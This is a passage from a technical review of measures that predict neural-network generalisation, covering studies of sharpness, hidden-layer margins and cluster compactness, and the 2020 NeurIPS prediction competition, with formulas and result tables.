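The results also depend on how finely the experiments are divided. Dziugaite and colleagues grouped all comparisons between the same two depths into one environment, regardless of the other settings, and did the same for the other hyperparameters. The worst sign-error of magnitude-aware flatness then fell well below 1. They also fitted a straight line from each measure to the size of the generalisation gap, choosing the line with the smallest worst-case error. Many measures beat a baseline that predicted the same gap for every network, so they contain some information that carries over between settings.

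### Measures that change when test error does not

Switching between standard optimisers or adjusting the learning rate often has little effect on test error. Zhang and Louis argue that a good generalisation measure should be similarly stable, and that many are not. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same rate, it was close to 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm again started above 100,000, and it fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. These changes barely affected test error.

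Linear regression offers a possible explanation. When there are more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one it reaches. Depending on the method, the norm of that solution may keep changing or level off as examples are added. Zhang and Louis suggest that something similar happens in deep networks.

Some measures also keep changing after the network has fitted its training set. With SGD, ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 passes through the data, and its path norm then slowly declined. With Adam, it took about 114 passes, and the path norm was still rising afterwards. This is probably because the scores keep growing after the fit, more so with Adam. The inverse output margin was steadier. It fell early and stayed low with both optimisers.

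Zhang and Louis measured instability by comparing pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. They took the median of |log C − log C′| over these pairs. Raising e to the power of this median gives the factor by which the measure typically differs between two such networks. The table shows medians over two data sets and three architectures.

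| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | 1 |
| Inverse output margin | 1.2 |
| Magnitude-aware flatness | 1.3 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initial weights (Frobenius norm) | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | About 10²⁸ |

Training stopped at either 100% training accuracy or a cross-entropy of 0.01, so these differences are not explained by training long after the networks had fit the data. The last figure is so large partly because it involves multiplication across many layers. For the shallowest architecture on CIFAR-10, the factor was about 38.

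These factors are weak evidence of how well a measure ranks networks. Squaring the path norm would raise its factor from 2.9 to about 8.6 without changing any ranking. The parameter count is perfectly stable, but it ranked networks poorly in 2019. Zhang and Louis accept that stability alone does not make a measure good. They also discuss the objection that optimisers do affect generalisation and a measure should reflect this. They reply that they object only to large changes in a measure when test error stays nearly the same.

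The PAC-Bayes bound has a different weakness. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with the same settings on handwritten digits (MNIST), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error was clearly lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, but the bound had nearly the same value on all three at any given training-set size. The 2019 study could not have revealed this, because it ranked networks on each data set separately.

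### A bound based on functions

As an alternative, Zhang and Louis recommend a bound that does not use the trained weights at all. It starts from the probability P that a network of the given architecture, with weights drawn at random, would label the whole training set correctly. A high P means that the architecture naturally favours functions that fit these data. For a classifier with two classes and n training examples, the error ε on new data satisfies

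−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

Here δ and γ are the accepted probabilities of failure for the draw of the training set and the draw of the function. Suppose n is 10,000, ln(1/P) is 1,000, and δ and γ are both 0.05. The right side is then about 0.102, so the error is below 9.7%. The guarantee is useful even though P is only e^(−1000), because the logarithm is divided by n.

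In Zhang and Louis's experiments, the bound ranked the three data sets correctly and rose steadily with the fraction of corrupted labels. Zhang and Louis also rearranged the pixels of MNIST images. With one fixed rearrangement of both training and test images, a fully connected network still had a test error of about 3%, and the bound stayed at 0.142. Separate random rearrangements raised the error to about 50% and the bound to 0.532.

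However, the bound can't replace a measure of trained networks. Zhang and Louis calculate P with a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network but leaves out feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representations to the data. The result depends only on the architecture and the training set, so two networks that differ only in their optimiser get the same value, even if one generalises much better. The bound also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, and a trained network may behave differently.

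### Sharpness after 2019

Researchers still cite the 2019 result as a reason to look for flat minima (solutions with low sharpness), as *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) does. Tests since 2019 have been much less favourable.

Adaptive sharpness, like the magnitude-aware version from 2019, is designed to avoid the rescaling problem, which Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had described in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). In its worst-case form, it is

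S(w) = max [L(w + δ) − L(w)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight

where L is the training loss and ρ sets the size of the change.

Besides the vision transformers trained on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness on 72 image classifiers based on CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images. Nearly all of these were fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. On three shifted versions of ImageNet, the flatter classifiers consistently did worse. Higher learning rates probably explain this, because they tend to produce flatter solutions but also move the network further from CLIP's original features, which cope better with shifts. They also tested 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds. On one set of unusual sentences, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

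Those networks were not all trained to nearly zero training error, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the 2019 one. They trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalised better. But across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, the correlation reached −0.68 for one version, so sharper networks tended to have lower test error.

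The same study uses a simple model to show why there may be no single definition of sharpness that works. The model is linear, and each of its coefficients β is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of those values. For β = (1, 0, 0, 0), both are 1. For β = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), average-case sharpness is 1.6 and worst-case sharpness is 0.4, so the first solution is flatter by the average-case definition and the second by the worst-case definition. Low average-case sharpness is the better sign of generalisation if the true relationship involves only a few inputs, and low worst-case sharpness is the better sign if it involves all of them about equally.

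In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that methods that improve generalisation often lead to sharper solutions. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under six conditions, using the same ten sets of starting weights in each. They measured sharpness with relative flatness, which does not change when layers are rescaled. Despite the measure's name, a higher value means a sharper solution.

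| Training condition | Gap (points) | Test accuracy (%) | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.1 | 72.0 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 27.9 | 72.1 | 60 |
| SAM | 20.6 | 79.4 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 19.8 | 80.2 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 10.4 | 88.6 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 6.9 | 90.8 | 4,971 |

The order is exactly the reverse of what the flatness hypothesis predicts, but the huge sharpness values for augmentation are hard to interpret. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of about 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM, while the other conditions reached about 100%. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that sharpness measured with cross-entropy can keep falling towards zero after a network has fitted its training set, because its scores grow. The networks trained without augmentation may look flat partly for this reason.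 The first four rows are a fairer comparison, and their sharpness differs much less, though still in the opposite direction to the prediction.

In a second experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but the solutions were sharper when the circles were closer together. Sharpness can therefore reflect a narrow gap between classes in the data, as well as memorisation.

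Varying the amount of training data can also reverse the relationship between flatness and generalisation. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of MNIST and other data sets. They then estimated how far each network's weights could move in random directions before the training loss on a small fraction of the data exceeded 0.1. Networks trained on more data were sharper, meaning their weights could move less, but they generalised much better. When Fan and colleagues varied the batch size instead, flatter solutions had higher test accuracy, as in older studies.

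Some researchers still defend flatness as a predictor of generalisation. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe work by Han and colleagues on networks that memorise their training data long before they begin to generalise. Preventing these networks from becoming flatter hindered the shift to generalising. Another defence is that researchers have not yet measured sharpness properly in transformers. Rescaling is not the only weight change that leaves a transformer's predictions intact, and according to recent work cited in *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), a meaningful measure has to account for the others too. Sharpness can thus still help to compare networks trained in similar ways, but the 2019 result does not hold across training methods and architectures in general.

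### Representation geometry in these tests

None of these tests covered the geometry of hidden representations. Dziugaite and colleagues adapted their measures from the 2019 study, which included no measures of that geometry, and Zhang and Louis tested the same families of measures. Relative flatness comes closest because it uses the penultimate layer, but it describes how the loss responds to changes in the final weights, not the shape of the class manifolds.

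The claim that geometric measures would fail in similar ways is therefore an inference, and some of the problems may not carry over. The ratio of within-class to between-class spread does not depend on the scale of the activations, so it would not drift with that scale as weight norms do. But the ratio could drift for a different reason, because class clusters can keep tightening after the network has fitted its training images.

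## Margins in the hidden layers

The margin was the first geometric measure of hidden representations to predict the generalisation gap across hundreds of networks. It is the distance from a representation to the decision boundary, where the correct class ties with another. This distance is measured between activations, so the same image has a different margin at every layer. The output margins in the 2019 study are instead differences between class scores.

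### The distance to the boundary

The layers up to a chosen hidden layer turn an image into a representation z, and the later layers turn z into class scores. Let g(z) = fᵢ(z) − fⱼ(z), where fᵢ is the score of the correct class and fⱼ is the highest score of any other class. The predicted class changes where g = 0, so the margin at the chosen layer is the length of the shortest step δ for which g(z + δ) = 0.

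Finding this step exactly is infeasible for a deep network, because the boundary is a complicated surface in a space with many dimensions. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) replaced g with a linear approximation around z:

g(z + δ) ≈ g(z) + ∇g(z) · δ

Setting the right side to zero gives ∇g(z) · δ = −g(z). The shortest step that satisfies this equation points directly against the gradient, and its length is

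d(z) = [fᵢ(z) − fⱼ(z)] / ‖∇fᵢ(z) − ∇fⱼ(z)‖

The gradients are taken with respect to the layer's activations, not the weights. The margin is negative if the network misclassifies the image.

The formula is exact when the remaining layers are linear. In the earlier example of cats and dogs in a layer with two units, suppose the cat score is 12 − z₁ and the dog score is z₁. The cat at (5, 5) has scores of 7 and 5, so g = 2. Since g(z) = 12 − 2z₁, its gradient is (−2, 0), which has length 2. The margin is 2/2 = 1, the distance from the point to the vertical line z₁ = 6.

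With ReLU units, the later layers are linear only within a limited region around z. If the boundary lies outside that region, the slope changes before the boundary is reached, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate the distance. The curved function g(z) = 4 − z², whose boundary is at z = 2, illustrates this. At z = 1.9 the formula gives 0.103, close to the true distance of 0.1, but at z = 0.5 it gives 3.75, when the true distance is 1.5.

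*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) compared the formula with a step-by-step search for the boundary in 20 networks. The formula was accurate for images close to the boundary and less reliable for those further away. Yet using the search instead improved the ranking of networks only slightly, raising the average Kendall's τ between first-layer margins and test accuracy from 0.51 to 0.53 across eight groups of networks. Errors in the approximation are therefore probably not the main reason hidden margins sometimes fail to predict generalisation.

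### From margins to a predicted gap

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) used these distances to predict the generalisation gap. Margins depend on the arbitrary scale of a layer's activations, so the researchers divided each margin by √ν. Here ν, the total variation, is the sum of the variances of all the layer's units over the training images, or equivalently the trace of their covariance matrix.

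For the four cats and four dogs together, the two units have variances of 11.5 and 2.5, so the total variation ν is 14 and √ν is about 3.74. The normalised margin of the cat at (5, 5) is 1/3.74, or 0.27. If both clouds shrink to half their size around their means, this cat moves to (4, 4) and its margin doubles to 2. The total variation falls to 10.25, and the normalised margin rises to 0.62. More compact classes therefore have larger normalised margins, as the geometric hypothesis requires.

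A network has as many margins at each layer as it has training images. The smallest one depends too much on outliers, so Jiang and colleagues summarised the distribution with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and two "fences" that mark how far the values extend beyond the quartiles, leaving out extreme cases. They did this for the input and three evenly spaced hidden layers, which gave 20 numbers per network, and fitted a linear regression:

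predicted gap = b + a₁ log θ₁ + a₂ log θ₂ + … + a₂₀ log θ₂₀

Here θ₁ to θ₂₀ are the margin statistics. They exclude misclassified training images, whose margins are negative and so have no logarithm. Unlike the measures in the 2019 study, this predictor has 21 coefficients that must be learned from other networks whose test accuracy is known.

### The 2018 results

Jiang and colleagues trained 756 networks in three pools: 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 216 ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-100. ResNet-32 is a 32-layer network with shortcuts that carry activations past some layers. The networks in each pool differed in width, weight decay, data augmentation and other settings. Generalisation gaps ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points in the first pool, 6 to 13.5 in the second and 1 to 75 in the third.

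The table shows how well the regression predicted the gaps of networks left out of the fit. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average gap. Each value is the mean over ten splits, with 90% of the networks in a pool used for fitting and 10% for testing.

| Margin statistics used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
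|---|---|---|---|
| Input and three hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The same, without normalisation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| The same, without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Input only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Output only, divided by a spectral-norm term | 0.70 | – | – |

Combining layers mattered most for the ResNets on CIFAR-10, where no single layer got above 0.33. The best layer was the last of the three hidden layers in both CIFAR-10 pools but the first on CIFAR-100.

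The output-only predictor used five statistics instead of 20, which put it at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tried just four statistics from their own set. These still reached 0.88 on the convolutional networks, but they had picked those four for performing best. They did not test the output-only predictor on ResNets, because it was unclear how to apply the underlying bound to networks with shortcuts.

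### Similar networks and unequal training loss

The 2018 test was easier than it looks, because the networks held back for testing came from the same pool as those used for fitting. A regression on all three pools together reached 0.93, but every architecture and data set could still appear in both the fitting and test sets, so the result does not show that coefficients learned on one kind of network would work on another. When Jiang and colleagues fitted the pools separately, the coefficient for the upper quartile at the first hidden layer was 0.96 for the convolutional networks, 1.44 for the ResNets on CIFAR-10 and −14.3 for those on CIFAR-100. Quartiles of the same distribution tend to rise and fall together, which makes individual coefficients unstable, but these differences are still a reason not to reuse the coefficients on other kinds of network.

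The networks also differed in how closely they fitted their training data. All of them trained for 380 passes through the data, regardless of the loss they reached. To obtain small gaps, Jiang and colleagues gave some networks such strong weight decay that their training accuracy fell. Margins may therefore have predicted the gap partly because they reflected how well each network had fitted its training images. In a 2019 study, Jiang and several of the same colleagues removed this difference in fit by stopping every network at the same cross-entropy.

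Whether a regression predicts the generalisation gap or test accuracy also matters when networks differ in training accuracy. When the 2018 regression included misclassified images and used no logarithms, its R² for the ResNets on CIFAR-10 was 0.61 for the gap but 0.96 for test accuracy.

Mouton repeated the regression on the 550 networks from the 2020 competition, which avoid the second problem because training stopped at a fixed loss. The networks fall into eight groups, each with one data set and one type of architecture. The regression used two statistics from each of up to three hidden layers. R² was between 0.63 and 0.93 in six groups, but only 0.38 and 0.30 in the other two, where test accuracies differed little. Hidden margins can therefore predict differences that training loss does not explain. But Mouton still fitted a separate regression for each group, so the first problem remains.

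The groups were also small for a regression with many coefficients. In one group, Mouton fitted a regression with 20 statistics to about 21 networks, and its average R² on the other networks was −2,215.

### Ranking networks without a regression

Mouton also ranked the competition networks directly by their mean margin at a layer. The table shows Kendall's τ between the mean margin and test accuracy, so a positive value means networks with larger margins tended to be more accurate. The last column shows constrained margins, a newer version measured at the input.

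| Data set (type of network) | Input | First hidden layer | Last hidden layer | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (VGG-like) | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| SVHN (Network in Network) | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| CINIC-10 (convolutional, batch normalisation) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| CINIC-10 (convolutional, no batch normalisation) | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Oxford Flowers (Network in Network) | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
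| Oxford Pets (Network in Network) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| FashionMNIST (VGG-like) | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented (Network in Network) | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.66 |

VGG and Network in Network are two families of convolutional network, and batch normalisation rescales activations during training.

Hidden margins predicted generalisation better than input margins on average, but whether they worked at all could depend on the layer chosen. For the VGG-like networks on CIFAR-10, the last layer was clearly better than the first, but on CINIC-10 it was nearly useless. There is no known way to choose the right layer in advance. The failures were also not tied to any one hyperparameter. When only dropout varied, τ for the first layer averaged 0.96 on SVHN and −0.53 on Oxford Flowers.

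### Margins along the main directions of the data

Input margins may predict generalisation poorly because the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. In handwritten digits, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. A network may change its answer when those pixels change slightly, but this is little help in predicting how well it will classify new digits.

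Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, therefore proposed constrained margins, which measure the distance to the boundary only along the directions in which the training images vary most. These are the leading principal components, the eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues. If P is a matrix with these directions as its rows, the first-order formula becomes

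d(x) = [fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)] / ‖P(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x))‖

Suppose the score difference is 10 and its gradient is (3, 4). The ordinary margin is 10/5 = 2. If only the first direction is allowed, the margin is 10/3, or about 3.3. In the experiments, a standard rule selected three to eight directions for each data set, although most of the images consist of 3,072 numbers.

The constrained margins in the table come from a step-by-step search. The search was worth the effort here, since the first-order formula gave an average τ of only 0.58. Mouton chose the rule for selecting directions using the first four groups in the table and held out the other four. The average τ was 0.64 on the first four and 0.68 on the held-out groups, so there is no sign that the method was tuned to the networks used to develop it.

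In the two groups where Mouton varied the choice of directions, the ten leading components worked much better than ten random ones, and adding more components brought the results back towards those of ordinary input margins.

Constrained margins fail in some cases. They did worst on CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, for unknown reasons. On CIFAR-10, networks with two convolutional layers showed a different relationship between margin and accuracy from those with six. Mouton also constructs an example where the method must fail. Two classes lie at −1 and 1 on one axis, and both vary far more along the other axes. The first principal component then runs almost parallel to the decision boundary, so the constrained margin is very large even though the classes are only two units apart.

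The best results in the table therefore come from distances between images rather than between hidden representations. This weakens the case that hidden layers are the natural place to measure geometry, although the network's response to the images still determines where the boundary lies.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) also measures margins in chosen directions. Its "generalization interval" is in effect the margin of one input along one direction. A theorem gives a lower bound on this interval. The bound grows with the output margin and shrinks as the class scores become more sensitive to movement in that direction. The theorem applies to a single input, so it does not show that average margins rank networks correctly.

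In another recent test, Nakai and colleagues included a simpler measure that combines the size of the weights with the 10th percentile of the margins.

### Margins based on optimal transport

Total variation is a crude measure of scale because it pools all the classes. Chuang and colleagues replaced it with k-variance, which is computed separately for each class. One draws two random sets of k representations from the class and pairs each point in one set with a point in the other to minimise the total distance. The k-variance is the average distance within pairs that one would expect over many such draws. For example, in a layer with one unit, the best pairing of the sets {1, 4} and {2, 6} is 1 with 2 and 4 with 6, and the average distance is 1.5.

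A class with two tight clumps far apart has a large ordinary variance but a small k-variance when k is large, because most points then have a match in their own clump. This makes k-variance better suited to classes with several natural subgroups, such as dogs photographed indoors and outdoors.

Chuang and colleagues used k-variance to derive a bound. For a fixed set of earlier layers, with probability at least 1 − δ,

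error on new data ≤ share of training images with output margin at most γ + average over classes of (L × V/γ) + √[log(1/δ) / 2m]

V is the k-variance of the class, where k is the number of training images in that class, and m is the total number of training images. L is the largest rate at which the output margin can change as the representation changes. The bound is low when classes are compact, margins are large and the scores do not change too abruptly.

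The measure they tested is based on this bound, but the bound's guarantee does not apply to it. Calculating L exactly takes too much computation, so they estimated it from the steepest gradient at the training images, and this estimate can be too low. The theorem also treats the earlier layers as fixed, whereas training adapts them to the training images. The k-variance of those images may therefore be lower than that of new ones.

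They tested several margins on the competition networks using the conditional mutual information score K from the 2019 study. The table gives K multiplied by 100, averaged over the eight groups. For an output margin, "layer" means the layer used to compute the k-variance.

| Margin | Normalised by | First layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Nothing | 5.3 | – |
| Output | Spectral norms | 2.4 | – |
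| Output | k-variance and L | 14.0 | 10.4 |
| Hidden | Nothing | 11.6 | 5.7 |
| Hidden | Total variation | 17.3 | 15.2 |
| Hidden | k-variance | 17.4 | 15.5 |

Chuang and colleagues report that their margins beat the alternatives in six of the eight groups, but this counts the best of four versions in each group. For hidden margins, k-variance is on average almost no better than total variation. Output margins improve more, and k-variance brings them fairly close to the hidden ones. Dividing output margins by spectral norms made them worse predictors than leaving them unnormalised, which suggests that the 2018 comparison used a weak form of output margin.

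K-variance did help in a test with random labels. Chuang and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with true labels and another with random ones, and both reached 100% training accuracy. At an intermediate layer, the two networks' margins were hardly distinguishable without k-variance but clearly different with it.

### Mislabelled images and pure noise

The average margin also depends on which images are in the training set. Mouton trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST, giving 20% of the images wrong labels in one experiment and replacing 20% with random noise in another. The wrong labels greatly reduced the margins of the correctly labelled images and increased the error on new data, so the smaller margins correctly indicated worse generalisation. The margins shrank partly because a mislabelled 3 lies among other 3s, and the boundary has to pass between them.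 However, the distance to the nearest image with a different label explained only about 17% of the variation in margins.

The noise images also had small margins, but the networks trained with them still classified new digits almost as well as networks trained on clean data. Someone comparing average margins could therefore wrongly conclude that a network generalises poorly when its training set only contains some harmless, unusual images. The risk is greatest when the networks have different training sets or have fitted different parts of the same one.

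Hidden-layer margins mostly showed the same differences between clean, mislabelled and noise images. But on MNIST, the margins shrank as networks became wider, even though wider networks generalised better. This decline mostly disappeared without normalisation, so dividing the margins by the total variation probably caused it. Normalisation removes the effect of activation scale, but margins from layers of different widths are still not fully comparable.

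## Tight class clusters and the 2020 prediction competition

Margins depend on where the decision boundary lies, whereas other measures use only how compact each class is and how far it is from the others. One such measure formed half of the winning entry in a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The competition also produced the 550 networks on which later researchers tested margins.

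### How the competition worked

Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its labelled training images and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The organisers, Jiang and colleagues, ran the code on their own servers without internet access, and in the development phase they allowed it about five minutes per network. They removed the networks' dropout layers and did not reveal the optimiser, but the code could still work out a network's depth and width.

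The networks formed eight tasks. There was no Task 3.

| Phase | Task | Data set (type of network) | Networks | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 | CIFAR-10 (VGG-like) | 96 | 66.8–86.3 |
| Public | 2 | SVHN (Network in Network) | 54 | 70.3–95.1 |
| Development | 4 | CINIC-10 (convolutional, batch normalisation) | 96 | 53.9–67.9 |
| Development | 5 | CINIC-10 (convolutional, no batch normalisation) | 64 | 25.3–66.7 |
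| Final | 6 | Oxford Flowers (Network in Network) | 96 | 58.4–73.9 |
| Final | 7 | Oxford Pets (Network in Network) | 48 | 44.8–51.8 |
| Final | 8 | FashionMNIST (VGG-like) | 64 | 90.4–93.6 |
| Final | 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented (Network in Network) | 32 | 84.4–93.1 |

Entrants could download the public networks and their test errors. For the development tasks, they saw only their scores on a leaderboard. Only the scores on the final tasks decided the winner, and entrants learned these after the competition closed.

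The final tasks also included datasets with more classes and fewer training images than the earlier tasks, which all had ten classes and at least 36,000 images. Oxford Flowers has 102 classes and 2,040 training images, and Oxford Pets has 37 classes and 3,680.

All the networks reached at least 99% training accuracy. None had skip connections, the shortcuts found in ResNets, so the results apply only to plain convolutional networks.

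The organisers scored each task with the conditional mutual information from the 2019 study and averaged the results. Scores are usually reported multiplied by 100. The score does not reflect the direction of a relationship, so a high value shows that a measure is informative, but not whether compact clusters go with small generalisation gaps or large ones.

### The Davies–Bouldin index

The winners, Natekar and Sharma, measured compactness with the Davies–Bouldin index, a standard score for the quality of a clustering. For each class i, Sᵢ is the root-mean-square distance of its representations from their mean, and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between the means of classes i and j. With κ classes, the index is

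DB = (1/κ) Σᵢ max over j ≠ i of (Sᵢ + Sⱼ)/Mᵢⱼ

The formula takes each class's largest overlap with any other class and averages these overlaps over all classes. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters.

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the average squared distance from the class mean is 5 for both classes, so S is √5, or about 2.24. The two means are 6 apart, so the index is (2.24 + 2.24)/6, or about 0.75. It falls to 0.37 if both clouds shrink to half their size. The ratio of within-class to between-class spread is 5/9 in this example, and the index is the square root of that ratio, as it is for any two equally spread classes.

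Natekar and Sharma made one change to the formula, replacing the maximum with the mean over all the other classes because this gave better results on most tasks. They also found that about 1% of the training images were enough for a reasonable estimate.

The result depends heavily on which layer is used. Natekar and Sharma expected the first layers to be uninformative because they mostly detect edges and simple shapes. On the public tasks, middle and late layers before the penultimate one did best. But these layers are hard to match across networks of different depths, so their general-purpose version used the first layer.

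| Layer used for the index | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.76 | 7.98 |
| Third from last | 25.22 | 22.19 |

Using knowledge of the models to choose the layer raised the CIFAR-10 score from 1.76 to 25.22. Natekar and Sharma argue that a practitioner would have such knowledge. But they could check their choices against the public networks' test errors, which someone who needed a prediction would not have. The higher scores show that intermediate layers contain information about the generalisation gap, but they don't show that someone could have picked the right layer in advance.

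### Averaging two images of the same class

The other half of the winning entry tests the network's behaviour. Natekar and Sharma averaged pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, and measured how often the network failed to predict that class.

They adapted this from mixup, a training method that blends images from different classes along with their labels. A network trained without mixup would probably do badly on such blends however well it generalised, so they blended only images from the same class. They preferred blending to crops or colour changes because it needs no knowledge of the type of data. It is also less likely to produce images unlike anything the network has seen.

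This test would be pointless at the penultimate layer, because the network computes the class scores from that layer with a linear map. If "cat" has the highest score at two points, it therefore also has the highest score halfway between them. The cats at (5, 5) and (1, 1), for example, average to (3, 3), which is still on the cats' side of the boundary. In earlier layers and in the images themselves, the region the network assigns to a class can be curved or broken up, so the midpoint may fall outside it.

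Averaging the images scored 22.75 on SVHN, and averaging the representations in the first convolutional layer scored 12.11. Neither worked on CIFAR-10, where they scored 0.00 and 2.24 respectively.

The winning measure is the Davies–Bouldin index multiplied by the error rate on averaged images. Neither factor depends on the scale of the activations, so the product is comparable across networks. But only the first factor describes the geometry of the representations, and Natekar and Sharma do not give separate scores for the two factors on the final tasks, so the win is only indirect evidence that compact clusters predict good generalisation.

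Their other two submissions used hidden-layer margins calculated on altered training images. One averaged pairs of images from the same class, and the other changed the contrast, flipped the images or zoomed in. The idea is that two networks can have equal margins on the original images while one has much smaller margins on slightly different images.

### Scores on the final tasks

The table shows the scores of the three submissions on all eight tasks.

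| Task | Index × errors on averaged images | Margins on averaged images | Margins on augmented images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| 2: SVHN | 32.05 | 47.33 | 44.60 |
| 4: CINIC-10, batch normalisation | 31.79 | 43.22 | 47.22 |
| 5: CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 15.92 | 34.57 | 22.82 |
| 6: Oxford Flowers | 43.99 | 11.46 | 8.67 |
| 7: Oxford Pets | 12.59 | 21.98 | 11.97 |
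| 8: FashionMNIST | 9.24 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, augmented | 25.86 | 20.78 | 15.25 |

The winning measure averaged 22.9 on the final tasks. If both orders are equally common among the pairs of networks, a score of 43.99 means that about 87% of pairs are ordered correctly, and a score of 9.24 means about 68%. These percentages are rough and apply to the least favourable choice of hyperparameters, because the score is the minimum over such choices.

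The score of 0.00 on the public CIFAR-10 task means that the measure gave no information for at least one of these choices. The errors on averaged images alone also scored 0.00 on that task, so that factor was probably responsible. On the augmented CIFAR-10 networks of Task 9, the same measure scored 25.86.

All three submissions had their lowest final score on FashionMNIST. The networks' test accuracies on this dataset span only about 3 points, so noise in the test set must make their ranking somewhat unreliable. But this cannot fully explain the low scores, because constrained margins reached a τ of 0.60 on the same networks.

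Several other methods did much worse on the final tasks than on the earlier ones. The table gives averages collected by Mouton, with the public and development tasks combined.

| Method | Tasks 1–5 | Tasks 6–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Index × errors on averaged images (winner) | 19.94 | 22.92 |
| Margins on averaged images | 31.56 | 13.93 |
| Margins on augmented images | 30.09 | 9.29 |
| Robustness to augmentation (runner-up) | 38.98 | 10.16 |
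| Output margins with k-variance, first layer | 21.51 | 6.48 |
| Hidden margins with k-variance, first layer | 27.29 | 7.55 |
| Accuracy over a range of blends | 23.05 | 24.18 |

According to Mouton, the organisers' own analysis, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021), found that the winning team's score dropped by 41% on the final tasks and the runner-up's by 76%. The winning measure's average score hardly changed, from 23.9 on the development tasks to 22.9 on the final ones. The 41% probably compares the final score with the team's best development score, 38.9, which came from a different measure, margins on averaged images. If so, the drop shows how badly the development tasks predicted which measure would win, not how unstable the winning measure was.

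According to Mouton, the organisers also found that measures based on augmentation were especially prone to overfitting the development tasks. An alteration that is harmless in one data set may matter in another, and some networks had already been trained on similar alterations.

Entrants had three attempts at the final tasks, so the winning score is the best of three. The winners, Natekar and Sharma, used each attempt for a different measure, while the runners-up tried different settings of a single measure. Mouton therefore considers the winners' scores more reliable.

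The last three rows of the table come from papers published after the organisers had released all the networks. Mouton points out that these papers do not report results separately for the earlier and final tasks. The k-variance margins, for example, looked good when averaged over all eight tasks but were weak on the last four. The best method on the final tasks tracks the network's accuracy as images are blended in different proportions, and beats the competition winner only slightly.

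Entries that did relatively well on the final tasks could also be unreliable on other tasks. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020) describes a measure of how well a network resists noise. It was clearly the best of the team's measures on the final tasks, except on FashionMNIST, where it did badly. Other measures did better on the earlier tasks.

The third-placed entry, *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020), also examined clusters. It connected images with similar representations and measured how strongly images from different classes were linked. The final phase had more classes, which forced the team to use fewer graphs and made its estimates less robust. The team still rose several places, and suspected that the added complexity had hurt the other entries more.

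### Variation within classes as a good sign

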